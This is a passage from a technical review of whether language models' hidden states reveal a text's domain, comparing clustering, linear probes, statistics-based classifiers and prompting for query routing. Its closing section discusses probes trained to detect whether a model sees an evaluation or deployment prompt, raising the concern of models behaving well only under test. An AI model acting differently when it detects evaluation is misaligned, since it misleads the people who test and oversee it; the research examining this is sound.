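A flat boundary can separate two groups even if they don't form clusters. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) offers visual evidence that clusters do exist. It maps a model's hidden states for MMLU exam questions at layers 2, 8 and 19, and questions on the same subject lie together at all three layers. The maps were made with t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Saglam and colleagues left out such plots because standard techniques often distort the original geometry, so the maps are better as illustrations than as measurements.

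*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well clusters of hidden states match exam subjects. It tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 9,181 MMLU questions covering 57 subjects. Each question appeared both alone and after worked examples, so the experiment directly tests whether the clusters depend on the prompt.

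The clustering algorithm that Doimo and colleagues used measures how densely the hidden states are packed around each question's last-token state. A cluster is a peak in this density, and the algorithm merges peaks when the dip between them could be due to chance. Unlike Aharoni and Goldberg, Doimo and colleagues didn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which considers every possible pair of questions. The clusters and the subject labels agree on a pair if both put the two questions together or both keep them apart. If A is the number of pairs they agree on, P the number of all pairs, and E the number of agreements expected by chance, then

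ARI = (A − E) / (P − E).

A perfect match scores 1, and a random assignment scores 0 on average.

Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27 in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. With five examples before each question, it peaked at 0.82, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively, although the appendix gives lower peaks of 0.65 for Llama 3 70B and 0.53 for Mistral 7B. At its best layer, Llama 3 8B formed 77 clusters, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Neighbouring clusters also tended to belong to related subjects, such as chemistry and physics.

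The low ARI scores without examples don't rule out separation by broad field, because the ARI is low when clusters are much broader than the labels. Suppose an exam has 60 subjects with 150 questions each, and a model sorts the questions perfectly into six fields of ten subjects. The ARI against the 60 subjects would be only about 0.16, although this clustering would be enough for a router that needed to tell medicine from law. Doimo and colleagues did find that clusters from the same broad field tended to lie close together.

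Still, without examples, the clusters were far from a clean division by field, and one in Llama 3 8B mixed 26 subjects. Their ARI also depended heavily on how readily the algorithm merged peaks. It fell to 0.02 under the strictest test for a separate peak and rose only to 0.28 under the most lenient. With five examples, the ARI stayed at around 0.8 even under the strictest test.

The high scores with examples may come from the examples themselves rather than the final question. Doimo and colleagues drew the examples from MMLU's development set, which contains five questions per subject. Examples on this benchmark normally come from the same subject as the question, and the description of the prompts as "contextually relevant" suggests that these did too. If so, every anatomy question came after the same five anatomy questions, though the order could vary. The last token's hidden state can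 carry information from all of this shared text, so the prompts might cluster even if the final question had no effect. A better test would place different anatomy examples before each question, or use examples from an unrelated subject.

Doimo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with about 6,700 questions from other collections, covering ten subjects. The index was again above 0.8 when the prompt included examples, so the effect isn't limited to MMLU. But the result doesn't show whether the hidden states cluster by subject or by shared wording. Some labels also match a single source. For example, all the reading-comprehension questions come from one dataset.

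Saglam and colleagues provide separate evidence that the prompt matters. They gave instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models the same questions with and without a 15-token sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The hidden states separated more reliably by whether the prompt included this sentence than by scientific field. An instruction unrelated to domain can therefore affect the last token's hidden state more than the subject of the text does.

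### Early and late layers

The studies also seem to disagree on which layers separate domains best. Saglam and colleagues report that separation increases towards the final layers. In Doimo and colleagues' experiment, with five examples in the prompt, clusters matched exam subjects best near the start, at about layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. The number of clusters in Llama 3 8B then fell from 60–70 to 10–20 around the middle layers.

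The tasks differed, however. The model must answer an MMLU question with a letter from A to D, so its later layers may group an anatomy question with a law question if both have the answer C. Doimo and colleagues observed this most clearly after fine-tuning the models on such questions. In the second half of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's layers, a few large clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in each cluster had the same answer letter. An abstract doesn't require a letter answer, but its likely continuation still depends on the field, so the later layers may preserve that information.

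The methods also measure different things. Density clusters reflect the largest differences among the vectors, while a flat boundary can use a small difference even when larger ones are present. A flat boundary could therefore still identify the subject in late layers, after the subject clusters have disappeared. The best layer for a router may depend on both the kind of query and the method of reading the states.

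### One number per layer

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also looked at all layers, but summarised each with a single number. They tested Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Their main data were 7,358 questions from 30 MMLU subjects, grouped into mathematics, biomedical, law and humanities. For comparison, they added texts from other collections, including GSM8K word problems, medical exam questions, court decisions and articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy.

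For a query whose last-token state at some layer has the numbers h₁ to h_d, the summary consists of

μ = (1/d) · Σ h_i  and  σ² = (1/d) · Σ (h_i − μ)².

The mean μ was less stable across models than the standard deviation σ, so Hipolito Garcia and colleagues use σ for most of their analysis. They plot σ against depth to get one curve per query, which they call a "latent domain-related trajectory". They also compute σ for a whole domain by pooling the values from all its queries, so it includes variation between queries as well as within each one.

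In the generative models, σ generally rose with depth, and queries from the same domain tended to follow similar curves. The encoder DeBERTa showed no clear pattern. Fine-tuned versions of Phi-3-mini mostly kept the original model's curves, which suggests that the pattern originates in pretraining. But in Llama 2 7B, most domains fell within similar ranges, and only the legal datasets stood out clearly. In several models, mathematics and biomedical questions overlapped. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute the overlap to the structured reasoning that both subjects require, but they don't test this, and question length could also explain it.

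They then tested whether changing the prompt style alters the curves. They applied different templates to 12 data sources, four each for mathematics, medicine and law, and left some queries without one. In Phi-3-mini, the curves varied in the early layers, especially for law, and stabilised from about layer 16 of 32. In Gemma-2B and Mistral 7B, too, the templates did not change the general shape of the curves.

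This is encouraging but doesn't show that the model recognises a domain regardless of wording. The templates changed together with the datasets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewording one question. The comparison also relies on how the curves look. Stable medical curves are useful only if they also stay separate from those of other domains, and in this experiment they still overlapped with the mathematics curves. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their domain curves may not carry over to other datasets with the same label.

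### What the standard deviation leaves out

A standard deviation discards almost everything in a hidden state. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so one token's states contain 131,072 numbers, of which the curve keeps 32. To see what disappears, one can rewrite the formula as

σ² = ‖h‖² / d − μ²,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. If the mean is close to zero, σ is just the length divided by a constant. The curve then shows how long the vector is at each layer but not which way it points.

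Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers. A medical text produces (2, 0, 0, −2) and a legal text produces (0, 2, −2, 0). Both vectors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, but they point in different directions, so a linear probe could easily tell them apart. Conversely, doubling every number in the medical vector would double its standard deviation without changing its direction. Two domains with overlapping curves may therefore be perfectly separable in the full vectors, which could be the case for mathematics and biomedicine.

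A few extreme numbers can also dominate the standard deviation. If one of 2,304 numbers equals 100 while the others have a typical size of 1, it accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. This is a realistic concern because individual dimensions differ greatly in importance. *Embracing Anisotropy* describes a test on a model with 2,304 dimensions, the same width as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Masking one dimension at a time lowered average exam accuracy by at least 4% for only 12 dimensions, and by 14.6% for the most important one. A standard deviation doesn't record which dimension is large, so two domains with extreme values in different dimensions could look the same.

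The curves contain some information about the datasets, which is mildly surprising for such a crude summary. But they are a poor way to judge how much domain information the full hidden states contain.

### The routing test

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues tested routing by combining their trained classifier with their lookup table. The classifier predicted one of the four domain labels from Phi-3-mini's hidden states, and the table matched that label to the maths, medical or original version of the model, which then answered the query.

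The baseline skips the prediction and sends each dataset to the version mapped to its domain. The comparison also includes a DeBERTa encoder, which the team fine-tuned to predict the same labels from the text. The figures below are the shares of questions answered correctly:

| Test set | Mapped model | Hidden-state classifier | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.683 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
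| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.395 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.060 |
| MEDMCQA (medical exams) | 0.258 | 0.270 | 0.261 |
| USMLE (medical licensing) | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.228 |
| CaseHOLD (court decisions) | 0.487 | 0.492 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.352 | 0.395 | 0.350 |

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute a 12.3% increase in average score, from 0.352 for the baseline to 0.395 for the hidden-state classifier, to the domain information in hidden states. About 95% of the increase comes from GSM8K and MATH. On the other four datasets, the classifier averages 0.417 and the baseline 0.414.

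Recognising mathematics cannot explain the gain on GSM8K. Every GSM8K item is a mathematics problem, so a perfect domain classifier would send them all to the maths version and score 0.400, the same as the baseline. The actual score was 0.560, so the classifier must have labelled some problems as biomedical, law or humanities. Assuming the maths version gives the same answers in both conditions, at least 16% of the problems must have gone to another version to raise the score by 16 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the minimum for MATH is about 9%.

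The wrong labels probably helped because the maths version was not the best choice for these problems. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to its training data. It may also have lost points for correct answers phrased differently, since GSM8K scoring requires an exact match with the final answer. The score from sending every query to the original Phi-3-mini would help to settle the matter, but it is missing. If that score were above 0.395, the router would have no advantage over a single model.

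Misrouting didn't always help. Another method in the same comparison, which classified the query by running a language model through both prefill and generation, scored 0.118 on GSM8K. It too must have sent many problems away from the maths version, but evidently to a worse alternative. The router's score therefore depends on which version receives the misrouted problems as well as on how many are misrouted.

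DeBERTa's scores match the baseline to within 0.005 on every dataset except MMLU, as one would expect if it nearly always identified the domain correctly. The scores don't prove this, because a wrong label has no effect when two versions perform equally well. But they are more consistent with accurate domain recognition than the hidden-state classifier's scores are, even though DeBERTa ranks lower in the table.

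The comparison with the semantic router also contains an arithmetic error. The router compares a query's semantic embedding with those of 1,000 example questions per domain. Its six scores are 0.658, 0.374, 0.064, 0.248, 0.255 and 0.480, which average 0.347, or 1.6% below the baseline. The table instead gives an average of 0.336 and a decrease of 9.2%, which are inconsistent with each other because 0.336 would be a decrease of about 4.5%. The corrected average puts the semantic router close to the baseline and narrows the supposed advantage of hidden states over text embeddings.

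Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also varied how many layers the classifier could use. Its routing began to beat the fine-tuned baseline at layer 26 and worked best with all 32, which they interpret as evidence that later layers maintain domain information. But they measured the accuracy of the final answers, which again changed most on GSM8K, so the extra layers may have improved the choice of model for word problems without making the domain labels more accurate.

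## Classifying a text without a task prompt

Unlike Hipolito Garcia and colleagues, who scored final answers, Chen and colleagues measured recognition directly. They used several methods to classify texts by the activations of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and also asked most of the models to name the class.

### Two sets of class statistics

Their two "training-free" methods, VecStat and NormStat, use the outputs y = Wz of a model's weight matrices W, where z is the input vector for one token. A text of T tokens therefore gives T vectors y₁, …, y_T at each matrix, each with d numbers.

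VecStat records the mean and variance of every coordinate over the text,

m = (1/T) · Σ y_t  and  v = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (y_t − m)²,

where the squaring applies to each coordinate separately. VecStat then measures how far these are from the stored statistics of class c by adding up, over all coordinates,

D = ½ · [log(v_c / v) + (v + (m − m_c)²) / v_c − 1],

where m_c and v_c are the mean and variance of the class. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that a text has a mean of 1 on some coordinate, the mathematics class has 1.5, the code class has 3, and all the variances are 1. The distance is then 0.125 to mathematics and 2 to code. VecStat averages the distances over all the weight matrices and returns the nearest class. In a second version, it ignores the variances and compares only the directions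 of m and m_c, using the cosine of the angle between them.

NormStat is much cruder. It replaces each vector with its length, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates,

r_t = ‖y_t‖ / √d,

and keeps only the mean and variance of r₁, … r_T. This leaves two numbers per matrix, compared with 2d for VecStat. For vectors with a mean near zero, r_t is the standard deviation that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues plotted.

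However, NormStat does not measure the length of the hidden states, because Chen and colleagues scale the inputs to unit length for numerical stability before multiplying them by W. The length of y then depends on how strongly W stretches a vector in the input's direction. NormStat therefore captures some information about direction from each matrix, and with several matrices in every layer, there are hundreds of them.

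For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained their two small networks on the same labelled texts. One network takes the last block's average vector as input, and the other takes that block's vector for the last token. The team also trained a linear probe on the average vector.

### When lengths are enough

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when a classifier can distinguish two classes using lengths alone. The theorem assumes that the classes are equally common and that their token vectors are drawn independently from bell-shaped distributions. It covers two extreme cases.

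In the first case, the clouds have the same spread, and their centres are equally far from the origin but in different directions. For example, suppose mathematics tokens scatter around (1, 0) in a plane and code tokens around (0, 1), with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves one cloud onto the other without changing the length of any vector. The lengths therefore have the same distribution in both classes, and any rule based only on length is wrong half the time, however long the text is.

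A rule that uses the coordinates does far better. It can average the vectors and choose mathematics if the first coordinate of the average is larger than the second. The probability of an error is then at most

exp(−T · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (8σ²)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres and σ² is the variance. In the example, the squared distance between the centres is 2, so the limit is exp(−T/4), or 0.7% for a text of 20 tokens.

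In the second case, both clouds are centred on the origin and differ only in spread. For example, the variance in each coordinate might be 1 for mathematics and 4 for code. Every direction is equally likely in both classes, so direction does not help to tell them apart. The average squared length tends towards 2 for mathematics and 8 for code. Even when the coordinates are known, the best possible rule is to choose code if the average is above about 3.7.

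Real activations can differ in both length and direction, and the theorem doesn't predict which difference dominates for a given pair of classes. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also far from independent, so errors will not fall as fast as the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues say they aren't claiming that activations follow this model. They use the theorem to explain their results, assuming that very different classes differ in length while similar ones differ mainly in direction.

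A second theorem shows that estimating VecStat's class averages to a given accuracy takes more labelled samples as d grows, but estimating NormStat's average does not. This is an advantage for NormStat only if the lengths separate the classes.

### Coarse classes

The easiest task was telling mathematics, code and general text apart. The labelled texts were 2,000 GSM8K word problems, 2,000 programs from the Magicoder collection and 165 exam questions on European history. On new word problems, new Magicoder programs and questions on American history, the cosine version of VecStat scored at least 99.8% with every model. But the general text was all history exam questions, which are a very small part of what a router would receive.

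MATH500 is a harder test because its problems come from a different collection. The table gives the percentage of its problems that each method classified as mathematics, averaged over three runs. "Asking" means the model received a description of the classes, without examples, and had to name the class.

| Model | NormStat | VecStat (cosine) | Linear probe | Network, average | Network, last token | Asking |
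|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.4 | 77.6 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 98.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2 | 85.6 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 94.5 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 88.5 | 92.3 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 99.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.6 | 92.3 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.4 | 93.4 | 68.9 | 79.3 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9 | 94.2 | 83.0 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.9 | 96.8 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

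No method is always best. The linear probe and the network on averaged vectors do worst, although both were nearly perfect on GSM8K with most of the models. They seem to have learned to recognise word problems more than mathematics. RoBERTa, a small text encoder that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the same labels, also scored only 42%, so reading hidden states is not the cause of the low scores.

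NormStat does surprisingly well on MATH500 but often fails on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It recognised 91% of them as code with Llama-3.2-1B, 25% with Qwen3-32B and only 10% with Qwen3-8B, whereas VecStat never scored below 95%. A HumanEval problem consists of the first lines of a function and an English description of what it should do, while the Magicoder examples are finished programs. The vector lengths apparently reflect this difference more than the shared subject of code.

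A router might not need the whole prefill. With Qwen3-1.7B, both methods were competitive using only the first 12 of 28 layers. When Chen and colleagues shortened the texts, VecStat stayed close to its best accuracy with 32 tokens, but NormStat needed about 128. This favours VecStat for short queries such as the ibuprofen question.

### Programming languages and branches of mathematics

Chen and colleagues tested whether each method could identify which of nine programming languages a program was in. VecStat scored at least 96% on every language with every model, and the trained classifiers scored between 97% and 100%. These results hardly support the paper's abstract, which gives distinguishing Java from Python as an example of a harder task on which trained classifiers have an advantage. Only NormStat failed, with accuracy on Qwen3-8B ranging from 28% for one language to 92% for another.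 This fits the theorem if programs in different languages produce vectors of similar length but different direction.

Branches of mathematics are a better example. Chen and colleagues used 800 labelled competition problems from each of seven branches. These are the unweighted averages of the seven accuracies, in per cent, where guessing would give about 14%:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
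| NormStat | 33.3 | 35.1 |
| VecStat (cosine) | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Linear probe | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| Network, average | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| Network, last token | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| Asking | 58.5 | 60.9 |

The trained classifiers' advantage over VecStat must come mostly from their training. VecStat treats all the weight matrices equally, while a trained classifier can rely on the few coordinates that differ between, say, algebra and number theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers do better because they can apply non-linear transformations, but the linear probe comes within about a point of the best network.

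One of the seven labels, "prealgebra", is a level of schooling rather than a branch of mathematics, and its problems include simple geometry, counting and number theory. With Qwen3-8B, VecStat correctly identified 2% of prealgebra problems, compared with 19% for asking the model and 52% for the linear probe. Excluding these problems reduces the linear probe's lead over VecStat from 23 percentage points to 18, so the label explains only a small part of the difference.

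The language model's size matters little here. Moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters changed the linear probe's average by half a point, and RoBERTa, which has a small fraction of those parameters, scored 77%. With 800 labelled problems per branch, the hidden states of a large model offer almost no gain in accuracy over a small encoder. Their remaining advantage is that they take no extra computation to obtain if the large model is going to process the text anyway.

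### Mixed texts

VecStat has a clearer advantage on texts that combine two classes. Its typical error in estimating the share of mathematics, in the experiment with interleaved mathematics and code on Qwen3-1.7B, was 0.12 when code came first and 0.09 when mathematics came first. NormStat's errors were 0.22 and 0.21, similar to those of the trained networks. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.35.

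VecStat might do well because its score is based on distances. If a quarter of a text's tokens are mathematical and the rest are code, its average vector should lie about a quarter of the way from the code average to the mathematics average, and so should its score. A trained classifier has only learned to decide which side of a boundary a text is on.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, in both orders. VecStat had the smallest error in six of the eight comparisons, and the network on averaged vectors had the smallest in the other two. However, they first adjusted each method's probabilities to fit the known proportions, which a router would not have. A program followed by an equation is also an easier mixture than the medical ethics question, where the same words belong to several domains.

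### Disguised texts

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the MATH500 problems to look like programming tasks, without changing the mathematics or the answer. The easy version adds a few words, such as asking what value "the function" should return. The medium version starts with the first line of a Python function and continues in prose. The hard version turns the problem into a bug report. The correct label is still "mathematics". The table shows accuracy on the medium version, in per cent:

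| Model | NormStat | VecStat (cosine) | Network, average | Network, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.2 | 32.4 | 14.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 85.1 | 56.4 | 19.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 63.6 | 12.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.3 | 55.8 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0 | 54.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 30.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

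The training-free methods were more robust with the three largest models, but the last-token network did best with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that training-free methods are generally more robust. However, the methods differ in the layers they use as well as in whether they are trained. VecStat and NormStat combine all the weight matrices in the model, whereas the trained classifiers use only the last block. The extra layers could account for the robustness, and a classifier trained on all the layers might be just as robust.

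NormStat's 80.7% with Qwen3-32B also calls for caution, because with the same model NormStat recognised only a quarter of the genuine programming problems in HumanEval. A classifier that rarely answers "code" will rarely misclassify mathematics made to look like code, even if it is poor at telling the two apart.

On the hard version, no method exceeded 12% accuracy with any model, and accuracy with the Qwen models was practically zero. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly, it classified 98% of the medium version and 64% of the hard version correctly, so the mathematics was still recognisable in most of the bug reports. This doesn't show that asking is more robust than probing, because GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the seven they probed.

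### Asking the same model

The fairest comparison between asking and probing uses the same model for both. When asked to do the coarse task, Qwen3-8B gave the right label for at least 99.4% of the texts in each of the five test collections. Asking was less reliable with smaller models. Qwen3-1.7B labelled only 51% of the GSM8K problems as mathematics, although VecStat identified all of them from the same model's activations.

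Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, did worse still. When asked, it gave the right label for 4% of the history questions and none of the HumanEval problems. Its activations still distinguished the classes, since the cosine version of VecStat scored at least 92% on every collection with this model.

Asking a capable model for the label can also fail. In a test with five natural languages, Qwen3-8B labelled 14% of Sinhala texts correctly, while VecStat and the trained classifiers recognised more than 99.9% of them. However, Sinhala has its own script, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the characters. The result therefore doesn't show that the model identifies the language internally.

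Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a similar gap in a more demanding task. They classified queries by the capabilities an assistant would need to answer them, which makes their classes kinds of task and not topics. Three yes-or-no questions define the classes:

- Does the answer require information from an external source?
- Does it require processing, such as a calculation or comparison?
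- Does the query ask for a change in the outside world, such as a booking?

The combinations give eight classes. The question "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" needs none of the three, while a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the highest needs all three.

Choo and colleagues used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took the last token's hidden state before the model generated anything. They trained one linear probe per question on 1,600 labelled queries, 200 from each class, and used separate queries to choose each probe's best layer. Half of the training queries came in sets of eight that shared a scenario and covered all eight classes, so the subject of these queries did not reveal the class.

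The probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the 920 test queries, depending on the model. Choo and colleagues also asked each model to classify the same queries, giving it the definitions and four worked examples. The models did worse than their probes, a pattern Choo and colleagues call "structured but silent". Llama 3.1 8B got all three answers right for 68.0% of the queries, compared with 94.0% for its probes, and the other models scored between 54.4% and 69.5%.

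### Do models know more than they say?

The probes learned from 1,600 labelled queries, but the prompt contained only four, so at least half of the eight classes had no example in it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models identify the right class internally but fail to output it.

Choo and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and word pairs in a query, on the same 1,600 labeled queries. It got all three answers right for 83.3% of the test queries, and adding short sequences of characters raised this to 86.0%. Neither version uses a language model, yet they beat Llama's own answers by 15 and 18 percentage points. By this measure, up to 18 of the 26 points by which Llama's probes beat its answers could come from the labels, leaving only 8 specific to the hidden states.

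The separate results for the three questions support this interpretation. Llama's probes beat its answers by 18 points on whether a query needs an external source, but by only 1 point on whether it asks for a change in the world. The prompt gave an explicit rule for identifying requests for change: follow the literal verb, so that "find a hotel" is not a request to book one. Whether a query needs an external source depends on a vaguer convention, under which information counts as available if the model already has it. A classifier can learn this convention from hundreds of examples, but the four examples the model saw are too few to establish it. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable interpretations of the definitions.

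A better test would give both methods the same information, for example by fine-tuning the model to answer with the 1,600 labels. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods access the model in different ways and that other prompts or training might close the gap.

But a second test shows that the hidden states contain information the text baselines miss. Choo and colleagues had GPT-5 write queries with misleading wording, checked them with another model and kept 220. One query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the query. Llama's probes got all three answers right for 60.5% of these queries, compared with 38.6% for the best text baseline, the bag of words, and 37.3% for a classifier on semantic embeddings.

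On the misleading queries, the probes' lead over the best text baseline grew from 8 points to 22. But the probes also lost more than a third of their accuracy, so they too relied partly on wording. They were least accurate when a query was designed to mislead about sources (73% on that question) or processing (67%), where guessing would give 50%. The misleading queries were used to compare the probes with the text baselines, so they don't show whether asking the model would have worked better.

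### When an instruction helps a probe

*Prompted probing* combines asking and probing. The researcher adds a question about the text to the input, ignores the model's answer, and trains a probe on the hidden states that the question produces. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o, training probes to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

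Prompted probes, which read the model's hidden states after it is given a question about the text, outperformed ordinary probes that read the last token without a question, especially when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, ordinary probes could outperform the model's own answers, so the question was no longer essential. Putting the question both before and after the text, rather than only after it, made little difference. Putting it only at the end takes less computation when there are several questions, because the model can process the text once and reuse the result.

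Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. This is plausible given how attention works. With a question, the next token is the answer, whereas without one the last token's state mainly has to support a prediction of how the text continues, which may have little to do with whether the text is violent. If so, labels and instructions would partly substitute for each other, because a question makes the information easier to detect and a large training set lets the probe detect it even when the signal is weak.

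*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, with prompts that name the task and the possible labels. The experiments used three generations of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and one task was to sort news into world, sports, business, and science and technology.

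Instructions greatly affected the models' written answers. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B produced a correct news label for 3% of the articles with minimal prompts and 51% with instructions. But when Pecher and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer, those on the middle layers were highly accurate with both kinds of prompt, and instructions usually improved accuracy only slightly. The probes were trained on as many examples as they were tested on, so this result is consistent with Tillman and Mossing's finding that instructions matter less when labels are plentiful.

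The clear exception was MMLU with Llama 3.1, where instructions improved the probes significantly. The label there was the letter of the correct answer, not the subject of the question. To predict the next word well, a model has to register that an article is about football, but working out the answer to an exam question is less useful before the text requests one. This may be why an instruction adds little for topic and more for properties that take work to determine.

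Studies disagree on whether adding examples to the prompt makes asking the model more competitive. Pecher and colleagues found that two examples per class improved the models' answers most consistently. Tillman and Mossing found that examples did not help and tended to make harassment and violence detection worse, perhaps because the passages were long. Chen and colleagues had mixed results, with three examples raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 87% to 98% but lowering Qwen3-8B's on HumanEval from 100% to 97%.

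### What takes the place of the prompt

A task prompt specifies which of a text's properties the model should report, such as its subject, language or format. Without a prompt, VecStat, NormStat and every kind of probe rely on labels to specify the property. Chen and colleagues used between 165 and 2,000 labelled texts per class for the coarse task, and Choo and colleagues used 200. With clustering, the person who looks at the clusters and names them chooses the property.

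A prompt is more flexible than labels because one can add a class by changing a sentence. VecStat and NormStat need labelled texts to compute statistics for the new class, but the other classes stay as they are. A trained classifier needs retraining with examples of every class. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing the necessary vectors for 1,000 classes would take about 20 gigabytes with Qwen3-32B, compared with 1.7 megabytes for NormStat's statistics.

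The labels also often come from a task prompt, as they did for WebOrganizer. GPT-5-mini wrote half of Choo and colleagues' training queries on instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the labels. In such cases, a large model follows the instruction a few thousand times in advance, and a classifier trained on the output then labels each new text with very little computation. This is worthwhile for a router that handles millions of queries, but for sorting a few hundred documents once, it is simpler to prompt a capable model.

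## Whether a probe reads the domain or something that accompanies it

An accurate probe shows that a model's hidden states differ between, say, mathematics and law items, but not which difference between the items the probe relies on. Different people compile the benchmarks for different subjects, and they choose different answer formats, lengths, templates and sometimes languages. GSM8K items are short word problems with numerical answers, while MMLU's law items are multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on both could learn the subject, the format or some mixture of the two. Format is a confounder here, meaning a property that varies together with the label.

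### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 mathematics items and 1,000 law items. In mathematics, 90% of the items are free-form, and in law, 90% are multiple choice. A probe responds only to format, and it labels every free-form item "mathematics" and every multiple-choice item "law":

| | Free-form | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 900 items, all correct | 100 items, all wrong |
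| Law | 100 items, all wrong | 900 items, all correct |

The probe classifies 1,800 of 2,000 items correctly, or 90%, without any information about the subject. Testing it on new items from the same dataset won't expose the problem, because a random test split has the same mix of formats as the training data. On a set where half the items in each subject are free-form, the same probe scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

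The table's separate cells also show failures that the overall score hides. Even in the unbalanced dataset, 200 items break the usual pairing of subject and format, and the probe gets all of them wrong. If every mathematics item were free-form and every law item multiple choice, the cells for these exceptions would be empty, and no analysis of the dataset could separate subject from format.

A score of 50% on the balanced set doesn't prove that the hidden states lack information about the subject, either, because the probe may have learned from unbalanced training data to ignore it. Suppose the hidden states also contain a yes-or-no signal that gives the right subject 80% of the time, whatever the format. When this signal and the format disagree in the unbalanced data, the format is right more often. An ideally trained probe would therefore ignore the signal and still score 90% on the unbalanced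 data and 50% on the balanced set. If it were trained on balanced data, it would use the signal and score 80%.

### Evaluation or deployment?

The clearest example of this problem comes from probes that several groups have trained to separate "evaluation" prompts from "deployment" prompts, rather than one subject from another. Safety researchers want to know whether models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, since a model that behaves well only during tests would make the results misleading. The evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks and the deployment prompts from chat logs, so the two sets differ in format as well as purpose.

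Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties with four sets of prompts:

- Evaluation in benchmark format: items from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a collection of school science questions.
- Deployment in casual format: the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared.
- Evaluation in casual format: the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.
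- Deployment in benchmark format: ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The probes were linear classifiers on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A "standard" probe learned from the first two sets only, as in earlier work. Devbunova first matched their lengths, because the benchmark items had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages only 113. A "paired" probe learned from all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation", at layer 24:

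| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's labels followed the format almost perfectly, and results at the other layers were nearly the same. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so it was responding to layout, not formality.

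At first, small defects in the rewritten prompts made the probe look less dependent on format than it was. DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly filled in answers to some of them, and the standard probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation". Removing the answers raised the figure to 94–95%.

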